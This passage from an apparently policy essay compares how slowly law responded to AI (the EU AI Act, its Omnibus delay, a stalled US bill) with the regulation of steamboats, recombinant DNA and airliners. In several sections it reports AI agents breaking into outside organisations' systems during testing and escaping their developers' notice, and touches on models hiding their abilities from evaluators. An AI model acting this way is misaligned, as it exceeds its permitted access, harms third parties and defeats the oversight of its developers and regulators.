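and 5.8 doublings multiply the starting value by about 55. So while the EU turned its proposal into law, the tasks that the best models could handle became about 55 times longer. At a doubling time of four months, an equally slow law would span about 9.8 doublings, or roughly 900-fold growth.

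Even then the Commission couldn't fine the developer of a general-purpose model for another two years. Splitting up the whole period shows where the time went:

| Stage | Days | Doublings at 207 days | Doublings at four months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal to political deal (9 December 2023) | 962 | 4.6 | 7.9 |
| Deal to entry into force | 236 | 1.1 | 1.9 |
| Entry into force to duties for general-purpose models | 366 | 1.8 | 3.0 |
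| Duties to power to fine | 365 | 1.8 | 3.0 |
| Total | 1,929 | 9.3 | 15.8 |

About 38% of the total time came after the law was in force, in waiting periods that lawmakers wrote into the text. Some waiting is sensible because companies need time to comply, but nothing about technology or legislative procedure forced lawmakers to put a year between the duties and the power to enforce them.

The 55-fold figure measures growth in the length of tasks, mostly from software work, that AI models can finish. It doesn't measure how much more dangerous AI became or how outdated the Act was when it arrived. Lawmakers revised the text along the way, and much of the Act concerns uses such as face recognition and credit scoring, which don't depend on a model's ability to finish long coding tasks.

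The multiple also doesn't show the starting point. A 55-fold rise from ten seconds gives about nine minutes, while the same rise from 16 hours gives 880 hours, or 22 working weeks. A delay that was tolerable when models could do very little may be much less tolerable now, even if the doubling time stays the same.

A faster law would not necessarily have been better. If the EU had adopted the Commission's text within a year, the Act would have preceded ChatGPT and contained no rules for general-purpose models.

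### Drafting and technical standards

Drafting took up half of the 1,929 days, partly because the technology changed during the talks. EU governments agreed on a joint position in December 2022, six days after ChatGPT's release. The European Parliament added rules for the models behind such products in June 2023, and negotiators spent the second half of that year reconciling the versions.

The rewritten Act was soon out of date again. In September 2026, The Indian Express reported that Valérie Hayer, a member of the European Parliament, said lawmakers "couldn't even conceive" of today's AI when they adopted the Act. She was referring to agents that act with little human oversight.

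Late technical standards caused a separate delay. The Act requires, for example, that a high-risk system be accurate and secure, but it leaves much of the engineering detail to European standards bodies. A company that follows an official standard is presumed to comply with the matching part of the law. Without a standard, the company and the inspector each have to work out what counts as accurate enough. The Commission asked for these standards in 2023, and the standards bodies missed their April 2025 deadline. The code of practice for general-purpose models also came late, in July 2025, about three weeks before the duties it explains took effect.

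Standards bodies work by consensus among experts, many of whom come from the companies that will have to follow the standards, and reaching consensus is slow. Standards for high-risk uses such as recruitment are missing largely because the experts haven't agreed on them yet. But experts can't standardise a method for preventing a frontier model from deceiving its testers until someone invents one, so slow progress in safety research also delays the law.

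Gabriele Mazzini, a lead author of the Act who left the Commission in 2024, told the newspaper that the goal had been to "pass the law and think about implementation later". His complaint suggests that legislating faster would have moved some of the delay to a later stage.

### Too few people to enforce the rules

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to inspect general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale in the EU and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The 7% limit cited in some reports applies to banned uses.

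The EU unit responsible for AI safety has about 40 people, and Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 in July. In April, Anthropic moved about 150 engineers to security and related work, almost four times as many people as the EU had hired to supervise the safety of every frontier developer selling there. The comparison is a little unfair, since a regulator checks work that companies do, but checking a frontier model takes scarce skills, and the AI companies are competing for the same people.

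The Act also provides for a scientific panel to advise on frontier models and their risks. The Commission appointed the panel's 60 members only in June 2026, ten months after the duties for general-purpose models began and two months before the enforcement powers did.

Even a regulator with enough staff can fall behind if it needs another country's permission to access a model. The EU's cybersecurity agency, Enisa, tests the most important models itself, but it waited months for access because the United States had temporarily stopped exports, according to ZDFheute's *Sorge vor Künstlicher Intelligenz*. An EU official conceded that this could happen again.

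National governments were also late in naming the authorities that would enforce the Act, which they had to do by August 2025. Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) reported in November 2026 that Germany now had its framework in place, with the Federal Network Agency in charge.

### Delay by choice

The EU made its largest postponement through a new law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Commission proposed it in November 2025, and it entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the duties for high-risk systems would have begun. These duties now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and policing, a delay of 16 months. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts, they start on 2 August 2028, a delay of a year.

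Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that the official reason for postponing duties under the AI Act was that standards and national authorities weren't ready in time. Fear of losing ground to American and Chinese companies also slowed implementation. These causes are hard to separate, because a government worried about competitiveness has less reason to speed up the standards. The Omnibus set new dates without linking them to the completion of standards, so another delay to the standards won't automatically postpone the duties again.

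The practical lag may be longer than the dates suggest, because the high-risk rules generally don't apply to systems that companies put on the market before the new dates, unless their makers significantly change the design afterwards.

The Omnibus took about 250 days from proposal to entry into force, roughly a fifth of the time the original Act needed. This is evidence that EU lawmaking is not inherently slow, although the Omnibus was a short amendment facing a deadline. Its main effect was to delay the rest of the Act.

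Similarly, Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, postponed it, and replaced it before it took effect. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the governor signed the replacement in May 2026 and that the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, objected to the loss of important safety and testing requirements.

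The British government said in July 2024 that it would seek to legislate for the developers of the most powerful models, but it has yet to produce a bill. By September 2026 it had not even published a consultation, according to Mondaq. That month a parliamentary committee called the existing legal framework "patchy and confused". Britain does have much of the expertise that the EU lacks. Its AI Security Institute is well respected for its testing, and the Budget gave the institute another £120 million, as Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up* reported. But Britain has few of the EU's powers. Companies take part in testing voluntarily, and Anthropic chose not to submit Claude Mythos 5.1 before release.

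### The stalled bill in Congress

Legislators in the United States reacted quickly to new capabilities and then stopped. In April 2026, Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, read Anthropic's warning that its Mythos model was too dangerous to release to the public. That day she approached Jay Obernolte, a Republican with a master's degree in AI, on the House floor, and they began drafting a bill. They published a draft on 4 June, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), and introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July.

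The bill covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. It would require safety assessments, independent audits and incident reports. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), it would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development or use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk".

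By September, the bill had stalled. Trahan said that some members wanted to wait until after the November elections, and others didn't want to regulate an industry that President Trump wanted to leave alone. Companies lobbied heavily, and members argued over details. The bill didn't get a vote even after reports that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had broken into other organisations.

The dispute over state laws is especially relevant to pace. The original bill would have barred states from adding their own duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting, and the June draft limited this ban to three years. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, objected that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Matt Schruers, head of a technology trade group, replied that differing state rules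 are costly, especially for small companies, and that the aim should be one consistent standard.

Both have a point, but Fiefia's is stronger on timing. A national standard that replaces state laws on the day it takes effect could simplify compliance without leaving a gap. Blocking state laws while Congress or an agency is still deciding what to require would stop the faster lawmakers and leave only the slower ones. States are active. Schruers's group counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). But the count covers every kind of AI bill, and very few of these laws concern catastrophic risk.

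On 19 November, Trahan released an outline that would let stricter state laws survive. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the new version would also add audits and disclosure for recursive self-improvement, and Obernolte hadn't agreed to the changes by 1 December. By then, 180 days had passed since the first draft, about one and a half doublings at the four-month rate.

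The elections made the bill more likely to pass, but its prospects still aren't good. Democrats won both chambers, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, and more than two dozen House members from both parties formed an AI safety caucus. But Trump can still veto legislation, and any bill that Congress hasn't passed by early January lapses and must be reintroduced.

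### A break-in during testing

The July attack on Hugging Face exposed a problem with the AI Act's scope that more staff or earlier deadlines wouldn't have solved. The agents that carried it out were part of OpenAI's own tests, and the Act generally excludes research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. The exclusion is reasonable in itself, because the law shouldn't needlessly hinder testing that lawmakers want companies to do. But lawmakers assumed that the effects of a test would stay inside the company.

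Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents. Some think it applies only to models already on the market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. A Commission official read it more broadly, saying the rules don't apply during testing but do once a model gets out and affects the EU market. People familiar with the Commission's plans have suggested that the incidents could instead count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December.

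The official's reading would let the Commission act after an escape, but it would give the law little influence over the isolation and monitoring that might prevent one. Treating the incidents as failures of risk assessment would apply the law earlier, because the Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to reduce systemic risks from developing a model as well as from selling it. However, a court may have to decide whether duties attached to a company's commercial models extend to the unreleased research model behind most of the July activity.

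At the time of the break-in, the duties for general-purpose models had applied for almost a year, but the Commission could not fine anyone for breaking them until about three weeks later.

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) calls the case the first real test of the rules, and similar cases will follow. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that Google said in September that a Gemini model had entered three real companies' systems during a cybersecurity test. Lawyers were still disputing the Act's reach in October, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

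The Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information that month and sent more specific questions on 6 November. It wanted to know how many incidents had happened and which had affected Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). But she said the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing.

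The Commission had opened no formal proceedings by the end of November. Late that month, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarised an open letter whose signatories urged EU leaders to use every power in the Act, including fines and removal from the market. They also worried that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. Formal cases can take years, and Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open them against both companies in December or January, five to six months after the break-in.

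Some EU politicians think that is too slow. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, said the Commission's working methods don't suit such a fast-changing field (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). American pressure may also be slowing enforcement, since an EU official told AFP that Europe's dependence on the United States affects it.

### Rules that arrived quickly

On 30 March 2023, 120 days after ChatGPT's release, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data. The authority said OpenAI had no legal basis for training on personal data and did not check users' ages. OpenAI withdrew the service in Italy and restored it about four weeks later, after adding privacy notices, a way to object to the use of personal data for training, and an age check.

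The authority could move quickly because it already had staff, the power to issue urgent orders, and a law to enforce, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. These had taken years to put in place, for other reasons. Its order covered only matters within that law. A data protection authority can demand an age check but would struggle to require a test of whether a model can build a cyberweapon.

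China also moved quickly, through its internet regulator, which published draft measures in April 2023 and had final rules in force 126 days later. The final rules were softer than the draft. For example, the draft required generated content to be true and accurate, while the final version asked providers to take effective steps to improve accuracy. They also excluded research and development that companies don't offer to the public in China, so a Chinese equivalent of the July break-in might raise much the same question about scope as the break-in did in Europe.

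The EU moved quickly on AI-made intimate images. Around the start of 2026, users of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, produced large numbers of sexualised images of real people. Lawmakers added a ban to the Omnibus, which they were already negotiating, and it has applied since 2 December 2026, about 11 months after the scandal.

The ban is also relevant to whether law can get companies to use safety techniques they already have. It applies to systems built to make such images. It also covers general-purpose tools whose design makes the images a foreseeable result, if the provider lacks adequate safeguards. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) explains that these safeguards should reflect the state of the art, with examples including refusal training, output filters and cleaned training data. A provider that relies only on its terms of use would find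 it hard to show that it complies.

The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that breaches of the ban can lead to fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, and that people can also enforce it directly in court. When the ban began, the Commission's guidelines on how it works were still a draft, open for comment until January.

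Eleven months is impressive for the EU, but that count starts years after the problem appeared. In 2019, an app called DeepNude made fake nude images of women from ordinary photographs. Measured from then, the legal lag was more than seven years, although some countries had their own laws against such images in the meantime. The EU's quick action was also helped by a scandal with obvious victims, a narrow rule that few people opposed, and a bill already in progress. A rule about frontier models may have none of these advantages until something has gone badly wrong.

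### Law that already exists

Many older laws cover AI without mentioning it, so counting only new AI laws overstates how far law lags behind the technology. Society for Computers & Law reports that Britain's data regulator found no need for new data protection duties for AI-driven advertising, since companies already need valid consent and remain accountable for automated decisions. It also reports that the country's financial regulator holds banks and insurers to the same duties whether or not they use AI.

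Courts and agencies have applied existing law to AI in individual cases. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal made Air Canada compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about a discount, under the ordinary law of negligent misrepresentation. In 2025, a US judge let a mother sue the chatbot company Character.AI under product liability law over her son's suicide. In 2023, the US Federal Trade Commission used its long-standing powers over unfair business practices to bar the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for five years, because the chain's system had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters.

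None of these cases needed a new statute, but that didn't always make them quick. Rite Aid used the system from 2012 to 2020, and the ban came 11 years after the practice began. Applying existing law shortens the wait for a rule, but a judgment may still take a long time. Pliauškaitė writes in *Notes from the IAPP Europe* that Europe's first generative AI case had reached the EU's top court by December 2026, four years after ChatGPT's release.

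Liability also works best when someone can show who caused which harm. The AI researcher Harshvardhan Pandit warned in the ZDFheute report that with agents, it isn't always clear whether the developer or the user is responsible. A new EU directive extends product liability to software sold after 9 December 2026, but it compensates individuals, so a hacked company would have to rely on other law. The Commission proposed a separate AI liability law in 2022 and dropped it in 2025. Members of the European Parliament from four party groups have now asked for one again. In the United States, two pending bills would let victims sue over hacking by AI agents, which suggests that their sponsors don't think existing law is enough.

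The European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026 to deal with practices that existing consumer law doesn't fully cover, such as addictive design.

### How long rulemaking takes

In the United States, lawmaking often continues after a statute passes, because Congress leaves many details to agencies. In a 2012 report, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined the 58 significant workplace safety standards that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration issued between 1981 and 2010. Each took between 15 months and 19 years, and the average was more than seven years. GAO blamed the delays on growing procedural requirements, changing priorities and the strong evidence that courts demand.

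At METR's original rate, the time horizon would double more than 13 times in the time OSHA takes, on average, to issue a standard. If an AI agency worked at that speed, its rules would probably describe models that were no longer in use.

But OSHA may not be typical. In *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance* (2010), Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee studied thousands of federal rules and found that procedural requirements didn't generally stop agencies from issuing many rules fairly quickly. They were testing the common criticism that US rulemaking has "ossified", meaning that hearings, reviews and lawsuits have nearly brought it to a halt. Their *Testing the Ossification Thesis* (2012) examined Interior Department rules from 1950 to 1990 and again found mixed and rather weak evidence that the problem was serious or widespread.

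The legal scholar Richard Pierce replied that most rules are minor, so a large sample is little help in understanding the few that are costly and controversial. The studies also measured different periods. GAO included the years OSHA spent preparing a proposal, while Yackee and Yackee mainly measured the time from a published proposal to the final rule. An agency that spends five years on its proposal and one year finishing the rule would look slow in GAO's study and fairly fast in theirs.

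Both findings can therefore be right. An agency could probably update a reporting form or a technical threshold for AI fairly quickly. A rule that stops a large company from releasing a profitable model would be more like an OSHA standard, which takes years to prepare and is then challenged in court.

### Whether law really trails technology

Some legal scholars think it is misleading to picture law as chasing technology. In *Recurring Dilemmas* (2007), Lyria Bennett Moses identified four legal problems that new technology can cause: a new activity may need its own rule, it may be unclear how an old rule applies, an old rule may cover too much or too little, or an old rule may have lost its purpose. Many new technologies cause none of these problems because existing law deals with them well.

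Her approach is more useful than a general complaint about slowness because the problems have different remedies. The July break-in is mainly a case of uncertainty, which a court ruling or clear guidance could settle without a new law. The Commission's 2021 draft covered too little, so lawmakers had to rewrite it. Recursive self-improvement may need a rule of its own, since few existing laws were written with it in mind.

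Meg Leta Jones, in *Does Technology Drive Law?* (2018), objects to the assumption that technology develops on its own while law can only react. People decide what to build and how to use it, and law influences those decisions. Courts and legislatures also decide what a new technology counts as legally, so countries can respond to the same invention differently. On her view, treating law as permanently late makes political choices seem inevitable.

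Recent events partly support her. The Italian order changed how ChatGPT worked. China, Italy and the United States faced the same product in 2023 and responded very differently. Governments could have decided differently on the EU's waiting periods, the Omnibus and the missing British bill.

Her argument is weaker where nobody has yet worked out what a good rule would require. With more political will, the Commission could have had a larger safety unit in 2024, but the unit still wouldn't have known how to test whether a frontier model was hiding its abilities.

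## What earlier technologies show

Steamboats, genetic engineering and airliners all spread while people were still finding out how they could go wrong. For each, the table shows when people recognised the hazard, when a technical remedy existed, when a binding rule required it, and what effect the rule had. Aviation has had too many hazards for a single set of dates, so the table covers only one, airliners flying into high ground.

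| Case (United States) | Hazard recognised | Remedy available | Binding rule | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steamboat boilers | 1816–17 | 1817 (proposed), 1836 (backed by experiments) | 1838 (weak), 1852 (strict) | From 1853, about 63% fewer explosions than the earlier trend implied |
| Recombinant DNA | 1973 | 1975–76 | 1976, for research with federal health funding | None measurable, because no known harm occurred |
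| Airliners hitting high ground | By the 1960s | About 1970 | December 1974, with a year to comply | Such crashes became much rarer |

### Steamboat boilers

Robert Fulton launched the first commercially successful steamboat in 1807, and the first deadly boiler explosion came in 1816. Within a year, according to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*, a panel set up by Philadelphia's city council recommended pressure tests for boilers and a second safety valve, which would let out steam when the pressure got too high. The second valve would be locked, because engineers who wanted more speed sometimes tampered with safety valves. The council passed the advice to the state legislature, which ignored it.

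At that time nobody was sure why boilers exploded. One popular theory was that water inside the boiler split into hydrogen and oxygen, and the hydrogen blew up. After an explosion killed about 60 people near Memphis in 1830, the US Treasury paid the Franklin Institute, a scientific society in Philadelphia, to investigate. Its researchers blew up test boilers in a quarry, disproved the hydrogen theory, and showed that a slow rise in pressure could burst a boiler as well as a sudden one. They recommended inspections in 1836, but few people on the rivers saw the report.

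The U.S. Congress passed the *Act to provide for the better security of the lives of passengers* only after the steamboat Moselle exploded near Cincinnati in April 1838 and killed well over a hundred people. The act required a boiler inspection every six months but didn't say what the inspector should test. A judge appointed an inspector when an owner asked for one, and the owner paid the inspector five dollars.

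Mashaw (2008), in *Administration and “The Democracy”*, explains why this failed. Inspectors competed for fees, and a captain could choose the most lenient one along his route. The Act also relied on the threat of punishment, but prosecutors brought only 18 cases in ten years and won nine. Six of those convicted had their penalties reduced or cancelled. Two of the Act's technical rules were mistakes. One required crews to open the safety valve at every stop, which could set off an explosion in some conditions. The other required iron rods or chains in the steering gear, which made boats so hard to steer that Congress dropped the rule in 1843.

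In August 1852, the U.S. Congress replaced this system for passenger boats. Inspectors had to test each boiler once a year by filling it with cold water and pumping it up to one and a half times its permitted working pressure. They could put one safety valve beyond the crew's control, and had to check that the boiler would get enough water even when the boat was stopped. They received salaries instead of fees, and licensed engineers.

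The 1852 Act also let a board of nine supervising inspectors write further rules. Mashaw reports that the board first met on 27 October, approved its first rules within a week, and had a substantial set ready when the Act took effect on 1 January 1853. It kept changing them as inspectors reported problems. Congress had taken much longer to create the board than the board took to write its rules.

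### What the steamboat law achieved

John G. Burke's "Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power" (1966), the best-known history of these laws, argues that explosions forced a reluctant country to accept federal regulation because owners' self-interest had failed to protect passengers. Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, in "Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux" (1994), question whether the unregulated system was failing. They compared explosions on the western rivers with the distance passengers and crew travelled. The table averages their yearly rates and uses their traffic estimates to calculate deaths.

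| Period | Explosions per 100 million person-miles | Deaths from explosions per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1825–29 | 4.4 | 18 |
| 1848–52 | 0.82 | 180 |
| 1853–60 | 0.23 | 72 |

Steamboat travel became much safer per mile long before the strict law. But traffic grew from about 50 million person-miles in 1825 to 2 billion in 1852, so yearly deaths still rose tenfold. Owners had a point when they told Congress in 1840 that steamboats were constantly getting safer, but people also had reason to be alarmed by the growing number of deaths. Similarly, an AI model that misbehaves less often than its predecessor can still do more harm in total if people use it far more.

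Langlois and colleagues found no detectable effect from the 1838 Act but a large one from the 1852 Act. From 1853 to 1860, explosions per mile were about 63% below what the earlier trend implied. If that trend had continued, steamboats would not have reached their 1853 level of safety until around 1864. On this estimate, the law brought the improvement forward by about a decade.

The exact size of the effect is uncertain because the estimate comes from a draft paper with only 36 years of data, and other things changed on the rivers at about the same time. But the researchers found no significant effect when they assumed that the change began in 1848 or 1850, which makes the law a more likely cause.

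The first year's results would have been misleading. The inspectors reported that deaths had fallen by 75%, though they declined to say whether the law was responsible. In 1853, a supporter of the law boasted in Scientific American's *The New Steamboat Law* that no passenger had died on the Mississippi or its tributaries since it took effect, while the magazine's *Steamboat Accidents* complained that many accidents were still happening. Figures from Langlois and colleagues imply that explosions on the western rivers killed 10 people in 1853 and 114 in 1854.

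The record is mixed on whether steamboat owners adopted known remedies before inspectors required them. In the years before 1852, many boats gained stronger boiler heads and "doctor pumps", which kept the boiler supplied with water at the dock. The pump improved safety and also let a boat keep up steam while loading, so it could leave without delay. A pressure test offered the owner no such commercial benefit and might show that an expensive boiler was unfit for use.

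Boiler pressure tests and locked valves were proposed in 1817, and in 1840 a Senate committee recommended many of the requirements that became law in 1852. Langlois and colleagues think the pressure tests were especially important to the law's effect, which suggests that many owners hadn't been testing their boilers properly. AI companies similarly have weak commercial incentives to adopt measures that mainly protect outsiders.

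Langlois and colleagues also suggest that the government's research may have done more for safety than its rules. In 1849 the Patent Office printed 10,000 copies of a report summarising the Franklin Institute's findings, compared with 500 separate copies of the original. So the government helped people find and learn about remedies as well as requiring their use.

Even the strict law had serious gaps. Voulgaris, in *From Steamboat Inspection Service to U.S. Coast Guard*, describes the loss of the steamboat Sultana in 1865. It was carrying more than 2,400 people, over six times its legal limit, and its captain had been too hurried to fully repair a damaged boiler. The explosion killed as many as 1,800 of them. In 1904, the General Slocum burned in New York a month after passing a safety inspection, killing more than 1,000 people.

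### Recombinant DNA

Recombinant DNA is DNA that researchers assemble from different sources. By 1973 they could insert foreign genes into bacteria, and some worried about accidentally creating a microbe that caused cancer or resisted antibiotics. In July 1974, the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone the riskiest experiments. As far as anyone knows, scientists complied. This voluntary moratorium covered a whole field, while in the AI pauses of 2026 individual companies stopped some of their own work.

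In February 1975, about 140 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and agreed that most recombinant DNA research could resume if precautions matched the estimated risk. They wanted physical containment, such as sealed laboratories, and biological containment, meaning bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. Suitable bacteria for the riskier permitted experiments didn't exist yet, so the field held off on those experiments until a team led by the microbiologist Roy Curtiss had bred some.

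The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, issued binding guidelines in June 1976, 23 months after Berg's letter. It could move quickly because it was setting conditions for its own grants, which didn't require a new law. A university that broke the rules could lose its funding. When the physician Martin Cline tried gene therapy on patients abroad in 1980 without the required approval, the NIH took away some of his grants. Congress considered several bills on recombinant DNA in the late 1970s and passed none.

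The same arrangement made the guidelines easy to revise. A funder can repeal a rule with a notice, whereas legislators often find it hard to repeal one once an agency and an industry have adapted to it. The NIH had an expert committee to advise on changes, and it paid for experiments to find out whether the feared hazards were real. In one, researchers put the DNA of a mouse virus into bacteria and found that the bacteria were far less infectious to mice than the virus. The NIH began relaxing the guidelines in 1978, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed few special precautions.

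Funding conditions don't bind people who pay for their own research, so the guidelines didn't apply to private biotechnology companies, though most said they would follow them. This limit would matter much more for AI, because private companies pay to develop most frontier models. A government could attach safety conditions to its contracts, but a company could turn the contracts down.

The effect of the precautions is also hard to judge. No recombinant organism is known to have caused an epidemic, but later evidence suggested that most of the experiments were never very dangerous. James Watson, who had signed Berg's letter, came to regret raising the alarm. The case is good evidence that researchers can pause and that rules can be introduced quickly and loosened later, but much weaker evidence that the precautions would have contained a dangerous organism.

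### Aviation and the 737 MAX

The United States began regulating civil aviation with the Air Commerce Act of 1926, which let the government license pilots, certify aircraft and investigate accidents. Many people in the industry wanted the law because fear of crashes was bad for business. When an aircraft crashes, investigators find out why, engineers design a remedy, and the regulator requires that remedy before it certifies the next design or lets existing aircraft stay in service.

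In 1954, two British Comet jets broke up in flight within three months. Investigators put a complete Comet cabin in a tank of water and repeatedly raised and lowered the pressure to simulate flights until the metal cracked. Manufacturers then learned to build aircraft that could survive a single crack, and regulators required this for certification.

Regulators can act quickly after an accident when a remedy already exists. By the early 1970s, engineers had built a device that warned pilots when they were about to hit the ground, and some airlines were fitting it. On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. That month, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ordered airlines to fit the device to their large jets within a year.

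After TWA Flight 514 crashed into a Virginia mountain in 1974, investigators learned that a United Airlines crew had nearly hit the same mountain six weeks earlier. United had warned its own pilots, but nobody had warned TWA's. In 1976 the government set up a confidential system for reporting near misses and asked NASA to run it, so that pilots wouldn't have to report their mistakes to their regulator. METR has proposed that AI companies log incidents systematically, which would serve a similar purpose.

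Certification also depends on judgements that can be wrong. John Downer, a sociologist, argues that regulators rely heavily on redundancy, meaning backup parts that take over when others fail, and that this reliance leads them to make imperfect predictions. His opening example is a British Airways Boeing 747 that lost power from all four engines over the Indian Ocean in 1982 after flying through volcanic ash. The crew restarted enough engines to land safely. Having four engines is a good defence only against faults that don't affect all of them at once. Similarly, several AI monitors help less if they miss the same problems.

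The Boeing 737 MAX showed what can go wrong when a regulator delegates certification work to the manufacturer. Crashes in October 2018 and March 2019 killed 346 people. The plane's flight-control software, MCAS, could push the nose down because of a false reading from a single sensor. Boeing made MCAS more powerful during development, but the FAA officials responsible for assessing it didn't fully understand the change. Boeing employees did much of the certification work on the FAA's behalf, and investigators later found that some of them had felt pressure from the company.

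The FAA failed because it no longer knew enough to notice what Boeing had left out. Delegation alone doesn't explain the failure. The FAA had delegated work for decades, partly because it could never hire enough specialists to check everything itself, and flying became much safer over that time. AI regulators may start out knowing too little to notice such omissions, since developers know far more about their models than anyone else does.

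The FAA also reacted too slowly to the first crash. In December 2018, the agency estimated that without a fix, the fault could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. It still let the aircraft fly while Boeing worked on the software. The second crash came 132 days after the first. The FAA grounded the aircraft three days later, after many other countries had done so, and didn't let it return to service for 20 months. Congress tightened the FAA's oversight of delegated work in December 2020.

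### How far the comparison with AI holds

*High-Pressure Steam Engines and Computer Software* (Leveson, 1994) drew lessons for software from early steam engines. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed modelling AI rules on those for aviation. Whether such comparisons hold depends on at least four things.

**Speed of change.** The western steamboat engine had reached its mature form by the end of the 1830s. A typical boiler was 42 inches across and made of quarter-inch iron, so Congress could write those measurements into law in 1852 and limit such boilers to 110 pounds per square inch. Airliners also change slowly. The 737 MAX is a later version of a plane that first flew in 1967.

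The boiler test gave each boiler a safety margin of 1.5, which yearly inspections could maintain because a boiler weakens slowly. If evaluators approved AI models with the same margin in time horizon, new models would exceed it in about 121 days at METR's original doubling time, or 71 days at a doubling time of four months. Danger may not grow as fast as the time horizon, but a yearly inspection of a company's models would clearly miss a lot.

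**Visibility of failures.** Steamboat explosions and airliner crashes are obvious. When the Moselle exploded, pieces of it landed on the other side of the Ohio River. AI failures are often harder to see. Anthropic took about three months to notice that its models had broken into real organisations. Recombinant DNA is a closer parallel to AI, because an escaped microbe might have spread for months before anyone linked it to a laboratory. Even a visible failure can be hard to explain. The Franklin Institute's report came 20 years after the first deadly boiler explosion.

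The small number of AI developers is fairly encouraging. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, whereas steamboat inspectors had to deal with hundreds of boats and their many owners. But the 737 MAX shows that a regulator can come to depend on a large company for information. The number of developers could also grow, and a developer that publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) can't recall every copy if someone finds a fault.

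If the pessimists are right about advanced AI, its most important difference from earlier technologies is that people may not survive the first serious failure. About 230 steamboats exploded in the three decades after 1816, and Congress, engineers and owners could keep learning because each explosion killed only the people on or near one boat. Air crashes also kill a limited number of people, although people didn't learn enough from the first 737 MAX crash to prevent the second. Learning from accidents doesn't work if the first one is an AI takeover or an engineered pandemic.

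Asilomar is the only one of the three cases in which people took strict precautions before a disaster. They could do so partly because there were few risky experiments, the researchers knew one another, and waiting cost them little money. AI companies stand to lose much more by waiting.

History is therefore a better guide to some AI risks than to others. Boilers and airliners are useful comparisons for AI failures that happen fairly often, leave evidence and do limited damage, such as faulty medical software or an agent that breaks into a company's systems. Their history supports using inspection, incident reporting and independent investigation for such failures. Asilomar is the closest comparison for failures that are hidden or irreversible, but it doesn't show whether the precautions would have worked against a serious hazard.

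### The bias in well-known cases

People usually remember technologies that became safer or had spectacular disasters, so these cases probably make regulation look more successful than it generally is. Factory boilers are a good check because they used the same technology as steamboats. Congress required strict inspection of steamboats in 1852, but *140 Years and Counting*, from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), says no US state had a legal code for boilers in the nineteenth century.

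In 1905, a boiler explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people. Massachusetts did not pass a boiler law until 1907, after the explosion, and ASME helped overcome manufacturers' objections to "needless government interference", according to J. F. Ahern's *History of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers Boiler and Pressure Vessel* (2015). In 1915, ASME published the first edition of a code for other states to use, and engineers have since expanded it from one small book to 28. Inspectors had long known how to test a boiler, but factory workers waited 55 years longer than steamboat passengers for a strict inspection law.

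Britain was also slow to regulate factory boilers. Bartrip's *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain* (1980) quotes a witness who told Parliament in 1870 that he couldn't understand why boilers under factories, often in the care of inexperienced people, were not inspected.

Slow, invisible harm is also easy to neglect. Companies began adding lead to petrol in 1923 to stop engines knocking, and public health experts warned about it at a government conference in 1925. Other ways to stop knocking, including alcohol, were known in the 1920s, but for about half a century no US rule made companies switch. The United States didn't start cutting the lead in petrol until the 1970s, and it banned leaded petrol for road vehicles only in 1996. Americans' blood lead levels fell sharply once the cuts began.

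No set of historical cases includes human extinction, because people can only study technologies that humanity survived. This would be true whether survival had been nearly certain or very lucky.

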